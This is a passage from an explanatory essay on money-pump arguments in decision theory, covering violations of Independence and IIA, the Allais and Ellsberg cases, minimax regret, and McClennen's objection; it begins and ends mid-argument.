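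That need not make the argument circular. Gustafsson argues that even a very cautious person should accept the principle, because the worse lottery carries at least as high a risk of every undesired result. He also notes that Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts a stronger dominance principle. So the argument extends Independence from a case its opponents accept to cases they dispute.

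The biconditional version rules out one more kind of violation by an agent with complete preferences: being indifferent between two prospects but not between their mixtures. Suppose she is indifferent between $1 million for sure and L, an even chance of $4 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $4 million (LpC) to a two-in-three chance of $1 million (ApC).

A small fee again produces a reversal. She prefers LpC to ApC by some margin, so she still prefers it if she has to pay, say, $100 whatever happens. She must then also prefer it if she pays the $100 only when E occurs, so she prefers L⁻pC to ApC. But she is indifferent between L and A ($1 million), so she prefers A to L⁻. The exploiter can therefore start her off with L⁻pC and charge her to avoid a swap of L⁻ for A.

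These derivations don't work for an agent with preferential gaps. If she prefers A to B but has a gap between ApC and BpC, she may have no preference between BpC and A⁻pC either. Gustafsson rules out such cases by assuming Completeness. In his 2020 paper, he saw this assumption as a problem, because he doubted that one could defend Completeness by showing what happens to an agent over a series of choices. *Money-Pump Arguments* does offer a pump for Completeness, and one for Transitivity that relies on Completeness.

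Both of those pumps also use backward induction. A critic who rejects backward induction therefore undermines two parts of the case for the strong version, the pump for Independence and the arguments for the other axioms it needs. This matters less in a dispute with Buchak, who already accepts both axioms because her theory ranks gambles by a single number, their risk-weighted expected utility.

### A pump against the Allais preferences

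The pump with the ticket fails against the Allais preferences (Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3) for a different reason. These preferences don't determine how the agent compares A with B, so we cannot predict whether she would accept the swap. But she does violate the condition that Gustafsson first called Independence for Constant Prospects and that *Money-Pump Arguments* renames Independence for Constant Outcomes. The book gives a separate pump against violations of this condition, the Constant-Outcomes Money Pump.

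She starts with a ticket that depends on a fair coin. Heads gives her Gamble 3 (an 11% chance of $1 million), and tails gives her Gamble 2 (a 10% chance of $5 million and an 89% chance of $1 million). In each case, this is the gamble she likes less in its pair. Before the toss, she can pay $100 to end all further offers. If she refuses, then once the coin has landed the exploiter offers her the gamble she prefers, for $200:

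| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every offer | Gamble 3 | Gamble 2 |
| Pay before the toss | Gamble 3 less $100 | Gamble 2 less $100 |
| Refuse before the toss, then accept | Gamble 4 less $200 | Gamble 1 less $200 |

If the fees are small enough, she would accept either swap. So if she refuses to pay before the toss, she expects to end up with the bottom row.

The ticket she starts with gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. An even chance of Gamble 4 or Gamble 1 gives her the same odds, so the swaps would cost her $200 and leave her overall prospects unchanged. She therefore pays $100 before the toss to stop herself from paying $200 after it. Yet she could have refused every offer, and whatever happens she ends up $100 worse off than if she had.

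The argument needs the same six assumptions as the pump with the ticket, plus one about dominance. The dominance assumption requires her to prefer the middle row to the bottom row because each result in the middle row has an equally likely counterpart in the bottom row that is the same except for a further loss of $100. Neither Allais preference conflicts with this assumption, and Buchak's stronger dominance principle implies it.

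The comparison depends on the assumption that only overall odds matter, because it pairs results that come about in different ways. For example, she might get her $1 million from Gamble 3 after heads in one row and from Gamble 1 after tails in another. An agent who cared how those odds came about could reject the comparison, but she would need a reason to care.

Unlike the pump with the ticket, this one also works on agents who do not look ahead. A myopic agent refuses to pay $100 for what she already has, and then pays $200 for whichever swap she is offered. A naive agent does the same, because she always prefers the plan of refusing every offer to paying before the toss. Both end up with the odds they started with and $200 less.

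However, they are not worse off in every possible case. After heads, for example, the swap may win them $5 million instead of $1 million. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore does not count Howard Raiffa's simpler trees from the 1960s, which have no offer before the toss, as money pumps, nor the similar tree in Gustafsson's own sequential dominance argument of 2020. The offer before the toss makes the loss certain, but only for an agent who foresees the swaps.

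### Bets with unknown odds

Daniel Ellsberg's urn, from 1961, is the other famous challenge to Independence. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red to one that pays $100 if it is black. They also prefer a $100 bet on black or yellow to one on red or yellow. In each pair they choose the bet with known odds. But the second pair only adds the same prize for yellow to both bets in the first, so the preferences have the same structure as Allais's.

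Gustafsson applies the Constant-Outcomes pump to them by treating p as the unknown probability that the ball is not yellow. But someone who dislikes unknown odds may not assign this event a probability. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) avoids this difficulty with an argument about preferences between bets that does not mention probabilities.

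In a version with two urns, one contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other contains them in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball from each. The agent prefers a bet on red from the known urn to a bet on red from the unknown urn, and has the same preference when betting on black.

Suppose she will learn whether the two balls match. If they do, a bet on red pays the same with either urn, and so does a bet on black. If they do not match, a bet on red from the known urn wins exactly when a bet on black from the unknown urn wins, and the other way round. There are two possibilities for what she would prefer in that case:

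- If she would like red from the unknown urn at least as much as red from the known urn, then she would like it at least as much whatever she learns. Yet she now prefers red from the known urn.
- Otherwise, she would prefer red from the known urn. Because the balls do not match, that amounts to preferring black from the unknown urn to black from the known urn. So she would like black from the unknown urn at least as much whatever she learns. Yet she now prefers black from the known urn.

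Either way, there is a bet on the known urn that she prefers now but would be willing to give up no matter what she learned. The exploiter gives her this bet with a small fee attached, so that she would prefer to swap even if she would otherwise be indifferent. She can then pay a further fee to keep the bet and end the matter, or she can refuse, learn whether the balls match and get the chance to swap. Because she foresees that she would swap, she pays the further fee.

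This tree has the same shape as the pump with the ticket, but here she pays to avoid learning something she could learn for free. Elga and Gustafsson assume that her preferences are complete and transitive and that, once she learns something, she ignores the payoffs in cases it rules out. Many theories that reject Independence are compatible with this last assumption, which concerns her preferences after she has learned something, whereas Independence concerns her preferences beforehand. The paper also has a companion tree for naive and myopic agents.

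### Seidenfeld's argument of 1988

Arguments that use an agent's foresight to show a problem with violating Independence are older than Gustafsson's pump. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, compared two ways to accommodate the Allais and Ellsberg preferences. One is to give up Independence, and the other is to give up the ordering axiom, which requires an agent to be able to rank all her options. Seidenfeld argued that giving up Independence leads to a kind of incoherence over time, which one can avoid by giving up ordering instead.

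Seidenfeld's agent chooses between bets in which an uncertain event, such as a horse race, decides which lottery with known odds she will get. As Elga and Gustafsson summarise the result, she has complete preferences, respects stochastic dominance and satisfies a condition like Continuity, but violates Independence. She also uses backward induction. Seidenfeld shows that in some series of choices she ends up with a lottery that she regarded from the outset as worse than something she could have guaranteed herself by choosing differently.

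The argument rests on the premise that if we replace an option at a later choice node with another that the agent likes equally well, the plans that were acceptable to her before remain acceptable. In *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, Rabinowicz identifies this premise about indifference as the source of the controversy.

The agent with the ticket shows why someone who rejects Independence might object to Seidenfeld's premise. Suppose she likes B, the even chance of $3 million, exactly as much as $800,000 for sure. At the start she can take ApC, a two-in-three chance of $1 million, or wait to see whether E occurs and then claim B. She prefers BpC to ApC, so she waits. If the $800,000 replaces B, waiting gives her a two-in-three chance of $800,000, which is worse than a two-in-three chance of $1 million, so she no longer waits. Replacing B with something she likes equally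 well has changed which plan is acceptable, contrary to the premise.

McClennen complained that the premise begged the question against people like her. Seidenfeld answered with a separate proof of the premise, which Rabinowicz disputed. Steele thinks many of the critics misidentified the critical issue, which she takes to be how to model an agent's future choice between options the agent is indifferent between. She finds the argument much more persuasive once one sees this, though she also considers ways to resist it.

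Gustafsson's pump does not raise that issue, because the agent strictly prefers A to B when she faces the swap, and she can predict what she will do. In the arguments for the stronger versions of Independence, Gustafsson removes the ties with small fees before the pump begins and relies on Transitivity and stochastic dominance where Seidenfeld relied on substitution.

Elga and Gustafsson also note that Seidenfeld's result requires a strong form of backward induction, in which the agent expects to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. In the pump with the ticket, by contrast, an agent who uses backward induction pays at once and then has no more choices to make.

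## The money pump against violations of Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives

In the Independence pumps, the exploiter could rely on the agent to compare two options the same way whatever else was on offer. An agent who violates IIA may compare them differently depending on what else is available, so an exploiter can change her choice by adding or removing options. McClennen's objection also applies to pumps for IIA. *Money-Pump Arguments* does not set out to defend IIA, so the pumps below are constructed examples aimed at one well-known rule that violates it.

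### Minimax regret

A farmer has to choose between three contracts for next summer, x, y and z, each for a different crop. She values x at 0 if the summer is dry and 10 if it is wet, y at 6 if dry and 5 if wet, and z, which could ruin her, at −20 if dry and 20 if wet. She has no idea how likely a wet summer is, so she can't work out expected utilities.

She uses minimax regret instead, a rule that goes back to Niehans and Savage. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, define the regret of an option f in a state s as the amount by which f falls short of the best option on the menu M in that state:

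reg(f, s) = max{u(g, s) : g in M} − u(f, s)

The farmer finds the worst regret that each option could bring and chooses the option for which this is smallest.

| Option | Payoff (dry, wet) | Regret if the menu is x, y | Worst | Regret if the menu is x, y, z | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0, 10 | 6, 0 | 6 | 6, 10 | 10 |
| y | 6, 5 | 0, 5 | 5 | 0, 15 | 15 |
| z | −20, 20 | | | 26, 0 | 26 |

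She chooses y when the options are x and y, but x when z is also available, which violates IIA. She would never choose z, but its availability raises the best possible result in a wet summer from 10 to 20. This adds 10 to the regret of both x and y in a wet summer, where y was already the worse of the two.

(This assumes that she has to pick a contract outright. If she could decide with a weighted coin, she would give x a probability of 5/11 when the menu is x and y. Adding z would then no longer produce a violation, but adding an option worth −100 in a dry summer and 11 in a wet one would. She would give that option no chance at all, yet it would raise the probability of x to 6/11.)

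Halpern and Leung give the example of a delivery robot that has fallen down some stairs with 1,000 cupcakes and broken either one or ten of them. Carrying on is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for new ones is worth 0 either way. Stopping to count is worth 5,001 if one is broken and −4,999 if ten are. Counting has the smallest worst regret, 4,999, so a robot that minimizes its worst regret will count. If it can also take a gamble with double the stakes of carrying on, the worst regret of counting rises to 14,999 while that of carrying on stays at 10,000, so it will carry on instead.

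The farmer's choices from pairs are transitive. She takes y over x, x over z, and y over z, so the offers that let the dean take money from someone with cyclic preferences would not work on her. Minimax regret can produce cycles with other options. With three states, for example, it selects (4, 0, 2) over (0, 2, 4), (0, 2, 4) over (2, 4, 0), and (2, 4, 0) over (4, 0, 2). But a pump that relied on such a cycle would not show that anything is wrong with violating IIA when there is no cycle.

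Minimax regret also satisfies a version of Independence. Suppose we mix every option on the menu with the same option h, so that the farmer gets her chosen option with probability p and h with probability 1 − p. In each state, h adds the same amount to every option's expected utility, so every regret shrinks by the factor p and her choice stays the same. Halpern and Leung state Independence for regret with the whole menu mixed in this way. The farmer is the reverse of someone with Allais preferences, who violates Independence but can satisfy IIA.

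### A pump that works on a myopic agent

The farmer starts with x. A dealer offers to swap it for y for a fee of 0.1. If she refuses, he leaves. If she accepts, he comes back with x and z and offers her either one in exchange for y and another 0.1. She knows all this beforehand.

If she is myopic, she treats the first offer as a choice between x, with a worst regret of 5.9, and y less 0.1, with a worst regret of 5.1, so she accepts. At the second offer, z is on the menu, and the worst regrets are 14.9 for y less 0.1, 10 for x less 0.2, and 26.1 for z less 0.2. So she swaps back to x and is 0.2 worse off than when she started, whatever the weather. The dealer could have charged her almost 0.5 for the first swap and almost 4.5 for the second.

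If she uses backward induction, she predicts that she would swap back. Accepting the first offer would therefore leave her with x less 0.2, while refusing it would leave her with x. On any menu, x less 0.2 has 0.2 more regret than x in both states, so she refuses the offer and keeps x.

A naive agent also avoids this pump. She compares four plans at the outset and keeps x, because its worst regret is lowest, at 9.8, compared with 10 for swapping there and back, 14.9 for ending up with y and 26.1 for ending up with z. So this pump has the same weakness as the standard pump against cyclic preferences, which is that it works only against an agent who doesn't use what she knows.

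### Paying to avoid a larger menu

In another tree, the farmer starts with y. The dealer will soon let her swap it for x or z at no charge, but she can pay him 0.1 now to cancel this offer.

Backward induction starts with the later choice, where x, y and z are available and she would take x. She therefore ends up with y less 0.1 if she pays and x if she doesn't. With only these two options on her menu, the worst regret is 5.1 for y less 0.1 and 5.9 for x, so she pays. Yet she could have kept y for free by refusing to pay and then refusing to swap. The dealer could charge anything below 0.5.

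Whether the pump works depends on what she counts as her menu at the first node. She could instead count every outcome she can still reach, including y and z. The best results are then 6 in a dry summer and 20 in a wet one. Her largest possible regret is 15.1 with y minus 0.1 and 10 with x, so she doesn't pay, and later she takes x as planned.

Myopic and naive agents don't pay either, because the myopic agent sees no reason to give up 0.1 for what she already has, and the naive agent already plans to take x.

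When someone who minimises regret uses backward induction, she first rules out the plans that she would not carry out. Halpern and Leung pointed out in 2013 that it is unclear whether those plans should still count as part of the menu when she works out her regrets. They mention that Takashi Hayashi, an economist who has studied regret in sequential decisions, leaves them out, but they think that one could justify either approach.

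The later paper *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung 2015) describes the difference in terms of what she would feel. If she leaves out the plans she cannot make herself follow, she does not regret being unable to commit to them. If she counts them, she still measures herself against them, even though she understands that her preferences may change.

The wider menu seems more natural for the farmer. She is free to take z, and the only reason she won't is that she won't want to. If regret is about what she could have had, it is hard to see why z should count at the second node but not at the first. A defender of minimax regret can therefore reasonably say that this tree relies on a questionable way of applying the rule.

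### When an option disappears

The wider menu does not protect the farmer in every tree. Suppose she starts with x and the dealer offers to swap it for z at no charge. She can accept, pay him 0.1 to make no more offers, or refuse without paying. If she refuses without paying, he withdraws z and offers to swap x for y, also at no charge.

At the second node only x and y are left, so she would take y. At the first node she therefore expects one of these outcomes:

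| First choice | She ends up with | Payoff (dry, wet) | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | z | −20, 20 | 26 |
| Pay | x less 0.1 | −0.1, 9.9 | 10.1 |
| Refuse | y | 6, 5 | 15 |

She pays 0.1 to keep x, which she could have kept for free by refusing both offers. Counting the free x as part of her menu makes no difference, because x is not the best option in either state and so doesn't change any of the regrets. The dealer could charge her almost 5.

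As in the pump with the ticket, she pays to avoid an offer she knows she would accept, and the argument needs only restricted backward induction. Myopic and naive agents again pay nothing. They refuse at the first node, expecting or planning to keep x, and then swap it for y.

The pump doesn't depend on the details of minimax regret. It works on any sophisticated agent who chooses only x from x, y and z but only y from x and y, provided that she considers only the outcomes she expects to end up with and that a small fee would not deter her from choosing x. A polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake appears to be such an agent, but he doesn't violate IIA if what he wants is a slice that is not the largest. He might pay a little to take the medium slice before someone else takes the large one, and he would then be paying for something he could not have had by waiting.

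Halpern and Leung's 2015 paper has a more lifelike case with this structure, about a student with an exam in two days. The numbers below are one choice that fits the conditions they set:

| Plan | Payoff (easy exam, hard exam) | Worst regret on day 1 | Worst regret on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0, 8 | 7 | |
| Play, then study | 3, 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Play both days | 7, 2 | 6 | 1 |

On the first day, she thinks it best to play now and study tomorrow. On the second day, she can no longer study both days, so she drops that plan from her menu. The best result she can now get in a hard exam is 3 rather than 8, so playing has the smaller worst regret, and she plays again. If she foresees this, she would pay a friend 0.1 to take her games away on the second day, because playing and then studying, minus the 0.1 payment, has a worst regret of 5.1, compared with 6 for playing both days.

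But she could keep comparing herself with someone who studied both days, even after she can no longer do that herself. The worst regrets on the second day would then be 5 for studying and 6 for playing, as on the first, so she would study without paying anyone. Halpern and Leung call plans that are no longer available forgone opportunities. They admit that caring about them may seem irrational, but point out that people often do, as when someone looking for a new job thinks about the career she might have had.

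They also prove in general that if the agent always measures regret against the same set of plans and learns nothing new about the world, she never comes to prefer another plan to the one she started on. The proof relies on IIA. Once the comparison set is fixed, each plan has a fixed worst-case regret, so the plan with the smallest still has the smallest after other plans become unavailable. Minimax regret violates IIA only when the comparison set changes along with the menu.

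The farmer can escape the pump in the same way. If she still counts z after the dealer has withdrawn it, the worst regrets at the second node are 10 for x and 15 for y. She would keep x, so she has no reason to pay. But her reason for keeping x is then an offer no longer open to her, which violates decision-tree separability, a principle that Hammond defends and Machina rejects.

Counting forgone opportunities does not always help if the agent learns something between her choices. Halpern and Leung describe a version in which the student finds out after the first day whether the exam will be hard or easy. At first she prefers to study on the second day, but she will prefer to play once she finds out, whether the exam is hard or easy.

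This also matters in econometrics, where researchers use minimax regret to choose rules for acting on data, such as when to approve a treatment. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, show that someone who chooses the best rule by this standard may want to depart from it after seeing the data. They also consider what would make her stick to it. Under certain conditions, following a minimax-regret rule is equivalent to maximising expected utility with a particular set of probabilities, called a least favourable prior. If she updated those probabilities on the data, she would have no reason to depart from the rule.

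But these probabilities need not be her own beliefs, and they depend on which options she has. If the farmer can decide by tossing a weighted coin, the least favourable probability of a dry summer is 5/11 when the menu is x and y, and 1/3 when z is added. She learns nothing about the weather from being offered z, so the two probabilities can't both be reasonable estimates.

Lim and Park therefore propose other criteria, for a sophisticated agent who predicts how she will choose after each possible set of data. She needs probabilities for the data she might see, but not for the underlying facts, and can find her best rule by backward induction. This avoids the inconsistency but brings her closer to expected utility theory than someone drawn to a rule without probabilities may want.

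### When backward induction agrees with planning ahead

The farmer pays in these trees because backward induction leads her to an outcome she would not have chosen from a list of complete plans. Huntley and Troffaes worked out exactly which agents always get the same outcome from both methods.

They describe an agent by her choice function c, which gives the options she is willing to choose from a menu, given what she has learned. At each node, working backwards, she discards whatever she would not choose and applies c again to what is left. The two methods agree in every tree if and only if her choice function satisfies four conditions:

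- IIA, in the form of Sen's property alpha.
- Insensitivity: if she removes from a menu only options that she would not choose, she chooses the same options as before.
- Backward mixture: suppose several plans give the same result unless an event A occurs. If she is willing to choose one of them beforehand, she must be willing to choose what it offers under A once she learns that A has occurred.
- Backward conditioning: roughly, once she learns that A has occurred, she does not distinguish between options that have the same results whenever A occurs.

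The last condition is mostly technical. The first two together are equivalent to path independence, which means that she can divide a menu into parts, choose from each part, and then choose among the winners, and still end up with what she would have chosen from the whole menu:

c(S ∪ T) = c(c(S) ∪ c(T))

The farmer who pays to avoid a larger menu violates this condition. Let S contain only y minus 0.1, and let T contain x, y and z. She would choose x from all four options. But if she first chooses x from T and then compares it with y minus 0.1, she chooses y minus 0.1.

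An agent can also satisfy IIA without satisfying path independence. *Acyclic population ethics and menu dependent relations* recommends relaxing path independence to property alpha when studying relations that depend on the menu. An agent who met only this weaker condition would satisfy IIA, but backward induction could still lead her away from her preferred plan.

The agent with the ticket violates backward mixture, because she chooses BpC over ApC beforehand but is unwilling to choose B over A once E has occurred. Backward mixture is therefore closely related to Independence. However, Huntley and Troffaes state it for events whose probabilities may be unknown, and it requires agreement in only one direction.

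They then test several rules for agents who are unsure of the odds and consider a set of possible probabilities. Two of these rules, E-admissibility and maximality, satisfy all four conditions. E-admissibility allows any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the set. Maximality rules out an option only if some other option has a higher expected utility under all of them. Both rules can leave the agent with several options that she can't rank, so backward induction does not require complete preferences.

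Two other rules fail because they violate backward mixture. Under interval dominance, an agent rejects an option if its highest possible expected utility is below another option's lowest. Suppose X has an expected utility of 1, Y between 2 and 3, and Z between 1 and 3. If an event with probability one half occurs, she will choose between X and Y, and otherwise she gets Z. Once the event has occurred, she rejects X. Beforehand, the plan to take X is worth between 1 and 2, and the plan to take Y between 1.5 and 3. These ranges overlap, so she does not reject the plan to take X.

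The other rule that fails is Γ-maximin, under which the agent picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility. This rule ranks all options in a single order, so it satisfies IIA. But backward induction can lead her to a worse result than another plan would have given her.

Huntley and Troffaes (2011) study a stricter requirement in a companion paper, *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*. A way of choosing is subtree perfect if what it recommends for the rest of a tree never depends on the larger tree around it. Suppose someone can take scones now or wait and choose between cake and ice cream. If she plans to wait and take ice cream, she should also choose ice cream when cake and ice cream are all she is ever offered.

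When the agent chooses among complete plans, subtree perfection requires more than agreement with backward induction. Her choices must follow a single ranking of all options, and the mixture condition must hold in both directions. An agent who rejects only options that are worse in every state meets the four conditions for backward induction but is not subtree perfect. Suppose Z is better than X in every state, but neither can be ranked against Y. Offered only X and Y, she is willing to take either. But if she could have taken Z earlier, she rejects the plan to wait for X, so the only acceptable plan that passes up Z is to wait for Y.

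### Is the defence circular?

These results seem to undermine the use of backward induction to defend IIA and Independence. Backward induction is guaranteed to give an agent a plan she approves of only if she already satisfies IIA and something like Independence, so someone who rejects either condition may ask why she should use backward induction at all. Huntley and Troffaes themselves find it "unclear whether backward induction has any justification beyond practicality".

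The best reply is that backward induction serves a different purpose in a money pump. In a large tree, it can serve as a shortcut that saves the agent from comparing every complete plan. The shortcut is useful only if it gives the same answer as that comparison would, and the four conditions specify when it does. In a money pump, the agent uses backward induction to take her own future choices into account. This makes sense even if she would not approve of the resulting plan, and it is most useful to someone whose later choices differ from her plans.

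The argument depends on the two methods disagreeing. If they always agreed for some agent, and she never chose a complete plan that was certain to leave her worse off than another plan would, backward induction could never lead her to pay for something she could have kept for free. The four conditions therefore describe agents who are safe from this kind of loss. A pump shows what can happen to someone who violates the conditions, and does not assume that she satisfies them.

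Backward induction alone does not impose IIA. In *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, Bossert and Sprumont (2013) consider games in which different people move at different nodes. They remove some of a game's outcomes and use backward induction to work out what the players would then do. They prove that for any pattern of choices from menus, there is a game that produces it.

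One of their small games produces exactly the farmer's choices. A manager decides which of two colleagues will pick a contract:

- The manager prefers y to x and x to z.
- The first colleague prefers z to y and y to x.
- The second colleague prefers x to y and y to z.

If all three contracts are available, the first colleague would pick z and the second would pick x, so the manager lets the second choose, and the result is x. If z is not available, the first colleague would pick y, so the manager lets the first choose, and the result is y. The manager and both colleagues use backward induction correctly, but together they violate IIA.

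If the same person moved at every node and ranked the outcomes the same way throughout, IIA would hold because of her fixed ranking, not because of backward induction. The farmer has no such ranking, but she can still predict what she will choose from each menu.

The pump assumes decision-tree separability, which is a different principle from IIA. Separability concerns options that the agent can no longer take, while IIA concerns options that she could take but doesn't. The farmer can consistently hold that z matters while it is on offer and stops mattering once it is gone. Halpern and Leung (2015) report that earlier work on regret in sequential decisions left forgone opportunities out of the menu. Theorists who do this accept separability and reject IIA, and the pump with the disappearing option is an argument against that combination. They can answer it by counting forgone opportunities,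 but then they have to explain why an expired offer should affect what it is rational to choose now.

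## McClennen's objection, premise by premise

Someone who uses minimax regret can answer the pumps one tree at a time. Edward McClennen had a more general answer, which covers IIA and Independence together. In the abstract of *Exploitable Preference Changes* (2009), he argues as follows:

1. People usually take money pumps to give an agent a solid practical reason to satisfy IIA and Independence.
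2. A money pump works on her only if she reasons about the offers by backward induction.
3. When she faces offers of this kind, she has no reason to think that the conclusions of backward induction are relevant.
4. So a rational agent can drop either axiom without creating any practical problem for herself.

McClennen does not reject backward induction in general, though he ends by asking whether it is questionable in other cases too. The abstract does not explain why he finds it unconvincing here. The explanations below are reconstructions based on his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* and the works that the 2009 chapter cites.

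### Which condition he calls IIA

The 2009 chapter's references include work by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky on bargaining theory, which has its own IIA. Suppose two people can divide 10 units of utility between them and get nothing if they disagree. They settle on 5 each. If every agreement that gives the second person more than 5 is then removed, Nash's condition requires them to still settle on 5 each. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution instead gives each person the same fraction of the most they could get. That maximum is now 10 for the first person and 5 for the second, so they get 6⅔ and 3⅓. As with the farmer's regret, options that nobody takes can matter because they determine the best available result.

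But the abstract is about a person whose own choices violate the axioms and who is worse off as a result, so McClennen almost certainly means the condition on individual choice. His 1990 book supports this. In the opening chapter, *Introduction and sketch of the main argument*, he bases the theory of rational choice on two principles, one of which is that a rational agent has a weak (complete and transitive) ordering of her options. He adds that theorists usually also assume tacitly that this ordering is context free, so that her ranking of two options does not depend on what else is available. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* equates IIA for preference orderings with what McClennen would call context-free ordering.

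Context-freedom is slightly stronger than IIA. Following Amartya Sen, McClennen divides it into property alpha, which is IIA as defined here, and property beta. An agent satisfies beta if, whenever she is willing to choose either of two options from a menu, adding options never leaves her willing to choose only one of them. Someone with a preferential gap between a job in Rome and a job in Oslo can violate beta. If these are her only offers, she is willing to take either. If she is also offered the Rome job at a slightly higher salary, she rejects the original Rome job but would still go to Oslo. She satisfies IIA, so a pump that worked on her would be an argument for Completeness, not IIA.

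### Money pumps as practical reasons

One objection can cover both axioms because the same kind of argument supports both. In *Pragmatic arguments*, another chapter of the 1990 book, McClennen says such an argument is meant to show that an agent who rejects the ordering or independence principle will sometimes serve her own interests less well than she could have. He found the shared form of argument striking because people had historically defended the two principles on quite different grounds.

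Defenders of money pumps disagree about how much such a loss proves. In *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints* (2008), Rabinowicz says that pragmatic arguments in general support only conditional advice, the same view he took of the dean's offers. Levi accepts pragmatic arguments about a single moment but holds that those about a series of choices have no force.

McClennen's conclusion would be a problem even for Gustafsson, who does not mind if the agent is unlikely to suffer the loss. Gustafsson still needs at least one possible series of offers in which the agent's preferences would make her pay even though she is otherwise rational. If there is no such series, the pumps reveal no defect in her preferences. But McClennen has to rule out every such series, not just show that they are rare or that the fees are small.

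### Do the pumps need backward induction?

In *A critique of the pragmatic arguments* (1990), McClennen made what looks like the opposite complaint, that these arguments beg the question against other ways of choosing and assume that the agent is myopic. The 2009 chapter cites the paper where Rabinowicz presented the pump with the persistent dean, who can take money even from an agent who looks ahead. McClennen may have changed his complaint in response to that paper.

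Taken literally, the claim that every pump requires backward induction is false for IIA. The farmer who swaps x for y and then pays to swap back loses money because she is myopic, and backward induction would have prevented the loss. The claim is closer to the truth for Independence. Only a sophisticated agent pays the $100 to keep her ticket and avoid the swap. Myopic and naive agents with the Allais preferences pay $200 for odds they already had, but in some cases they end up better off.

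McClennen's claim is more plausible if it concerns only agents who take into account what they will do later. A defender of IIA can't rely on the farmer's back-and-forth swaps, because the farmer could keep her preferences and avoid the swaps by looking ahead. To exploit a farmer who looks ahead, the dealer has to make her pay to prevent her own later choice, and she pays only because she predicts what she would choose.

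Giving up backward induction does not guarantee that the agent is safe. In *Formalizing a pragmatic perspective*, McClennen accepts that a myopic agent who violates either principle typically, "perhaps even invariably", runs into trouble. His conclusion requires a way of choosing that avoids the losses of both the myopic agent and the sophisticated one.

### McClennen's case for giving up separability

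McClennen appeals to resolute choice. His 1990 book is organised around three conditions on how an agent chooses in a decision tree: separability; dynamic consistency, which requires her to carry out the plan she adopts; and normal-form/extensive-form coincidence, which requires her to adopt the plan she would pick from a list of complete plans.

In some trees, an agent who violates context-freedom or Independence cannot meet all three. For the agent with the ticket, the best plan on the list is to refuse both offers, but separability requires her to accept the swap when it comes. She has to give up one of the conditions:

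| Agent | Condition she gives up | What she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Dynamic consistency | A two-in-three chance of $1 million |
| Sophisticated | Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence | A one-in-three chance of $3 million, less $100 |
| Resolute | Separability | A one-in-three chance of $3 million |

McClennen's term "myopic" covers the agent called naive here. By the preferences held at the start, the resolute agent does best and the naive agent worst.

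*The feasibility of resolute choice*, also from the 1990 book, describes a case much like the ticket one. An entrepreneur offers his services for a modest fee, and a sophisticated agent hires him even though she would do better by acting for herself, whatever happens. McClennen and Gustafsson therefore agree that a sophisticated agent may pay for something she could have had for free. Gustafsson, who assumes separability when he builds his pumps, blames her preferences, while McClennen thinks her preferences may be fine and she should give up separability.

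So her paying does not settle the dispute. Gustafsson needs independent reasons to think that rationality requires separability, and McClennen needs to show that an agent can be rational without satisfying it.

### Three ways to find backward induction unconvincing

The 2009 abstract fits at least three complaints about backward induction, and the chapter's references include work relevant to each.

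One complaint is that the agent has no reason to expect rational choices after a mistake. McClennen cites Robert Aumann's paper on the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to end the game or to pass and let the total prize grow. By backward induction, the first player should end the game at once. That conclusion depends on what the second player would do after a pass, but by the same reasoning a pass would be a mistake. The agent with the ticket seems to be in a similar position. She is offered the swap only if she refuses to pay the $100, and by backward induction she should pay.

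This complaint would defeat the pumps only if they depended on trusting someone who has already made a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz say that their pumps need only restricted backward induction, and Elga and Gustafsson say the same of theirs. A critic would therefore have to find fault with that weaker assumption or show that the pumps need more.

A different complaint is that the agent need not treat her later self as an opponent whose moves she must predict. The players in the centipede game have separate interests, but the ticket belongs to one person, who can decide now what she will do about the swap. This complaint fits both McClennen's earlier defence of resolute choice and his claim that the conclusions of backward induction are not relevant. Those conclusions may be correct about what she would do without a plan and still have no bearing on what she will do if she has one.

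Here McClennen would have to show that the agent can keep to a plan she would rather drop, and that it is rational for her to do so. In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, he discusses the opposing view that people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out, so someone who sets out to be resolute ends up behaving like a myopic agent. He grants that if this is right, his criticism of sophisticated choice fails, because a plan the agent can't carry out is not a better alternative to the one she follows.

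The remaining complaint is that she can refuse to deal. McClennen cites Schick, who gave this reply to the standard pump. The complaint succeeds only if refusing lets her keep what she has without paying, even if the other two complaints fail.

### Why refusing to deal is not enough

In Schick's case, the agent can protect herself with a single refusal, because it ends the series. In the pumps that catch an agent with foresight, however, she has to refuse both the swap and the buy-out to keep her ticket for free, and she predicts that she will accept the swap. She could plan to refuse both offers, but she expects that she would not carry out the plan. The farmer is in the same position in the tree where z disappears.

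The agent also cannot wait until she has lost some money and then stop, because the exploiter with the ticket collects a single payment before anything else has happened. This differs from McClennen's description of a money pump as a series of rounds in which the agent pays a little each time, which suggests that she could learn from the early rounds.

She might reply that she is fairly sure she would refuse the swap. A simple model shows how sure she would have to be. Suppose she values money in proportion to the amount but gives any probability below 1 only 60% of its usual weight. Then $1 million for sure is worth $1,000,000 to her, and an even chance of $3 million is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × $3,000,000 = $900,000. A one-in-three chance of $3 million is worth $600,000 and a two-in-three chance of $1 million is worth $400,000, so she has the preferences that the pump targets.

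Let q be the probability that she would accept the swap if the exploiter offered it. Refusing the buy-out is then worth

(1 − q) × $600,000 + q × $400,000 = $600,000 − q × $200,000

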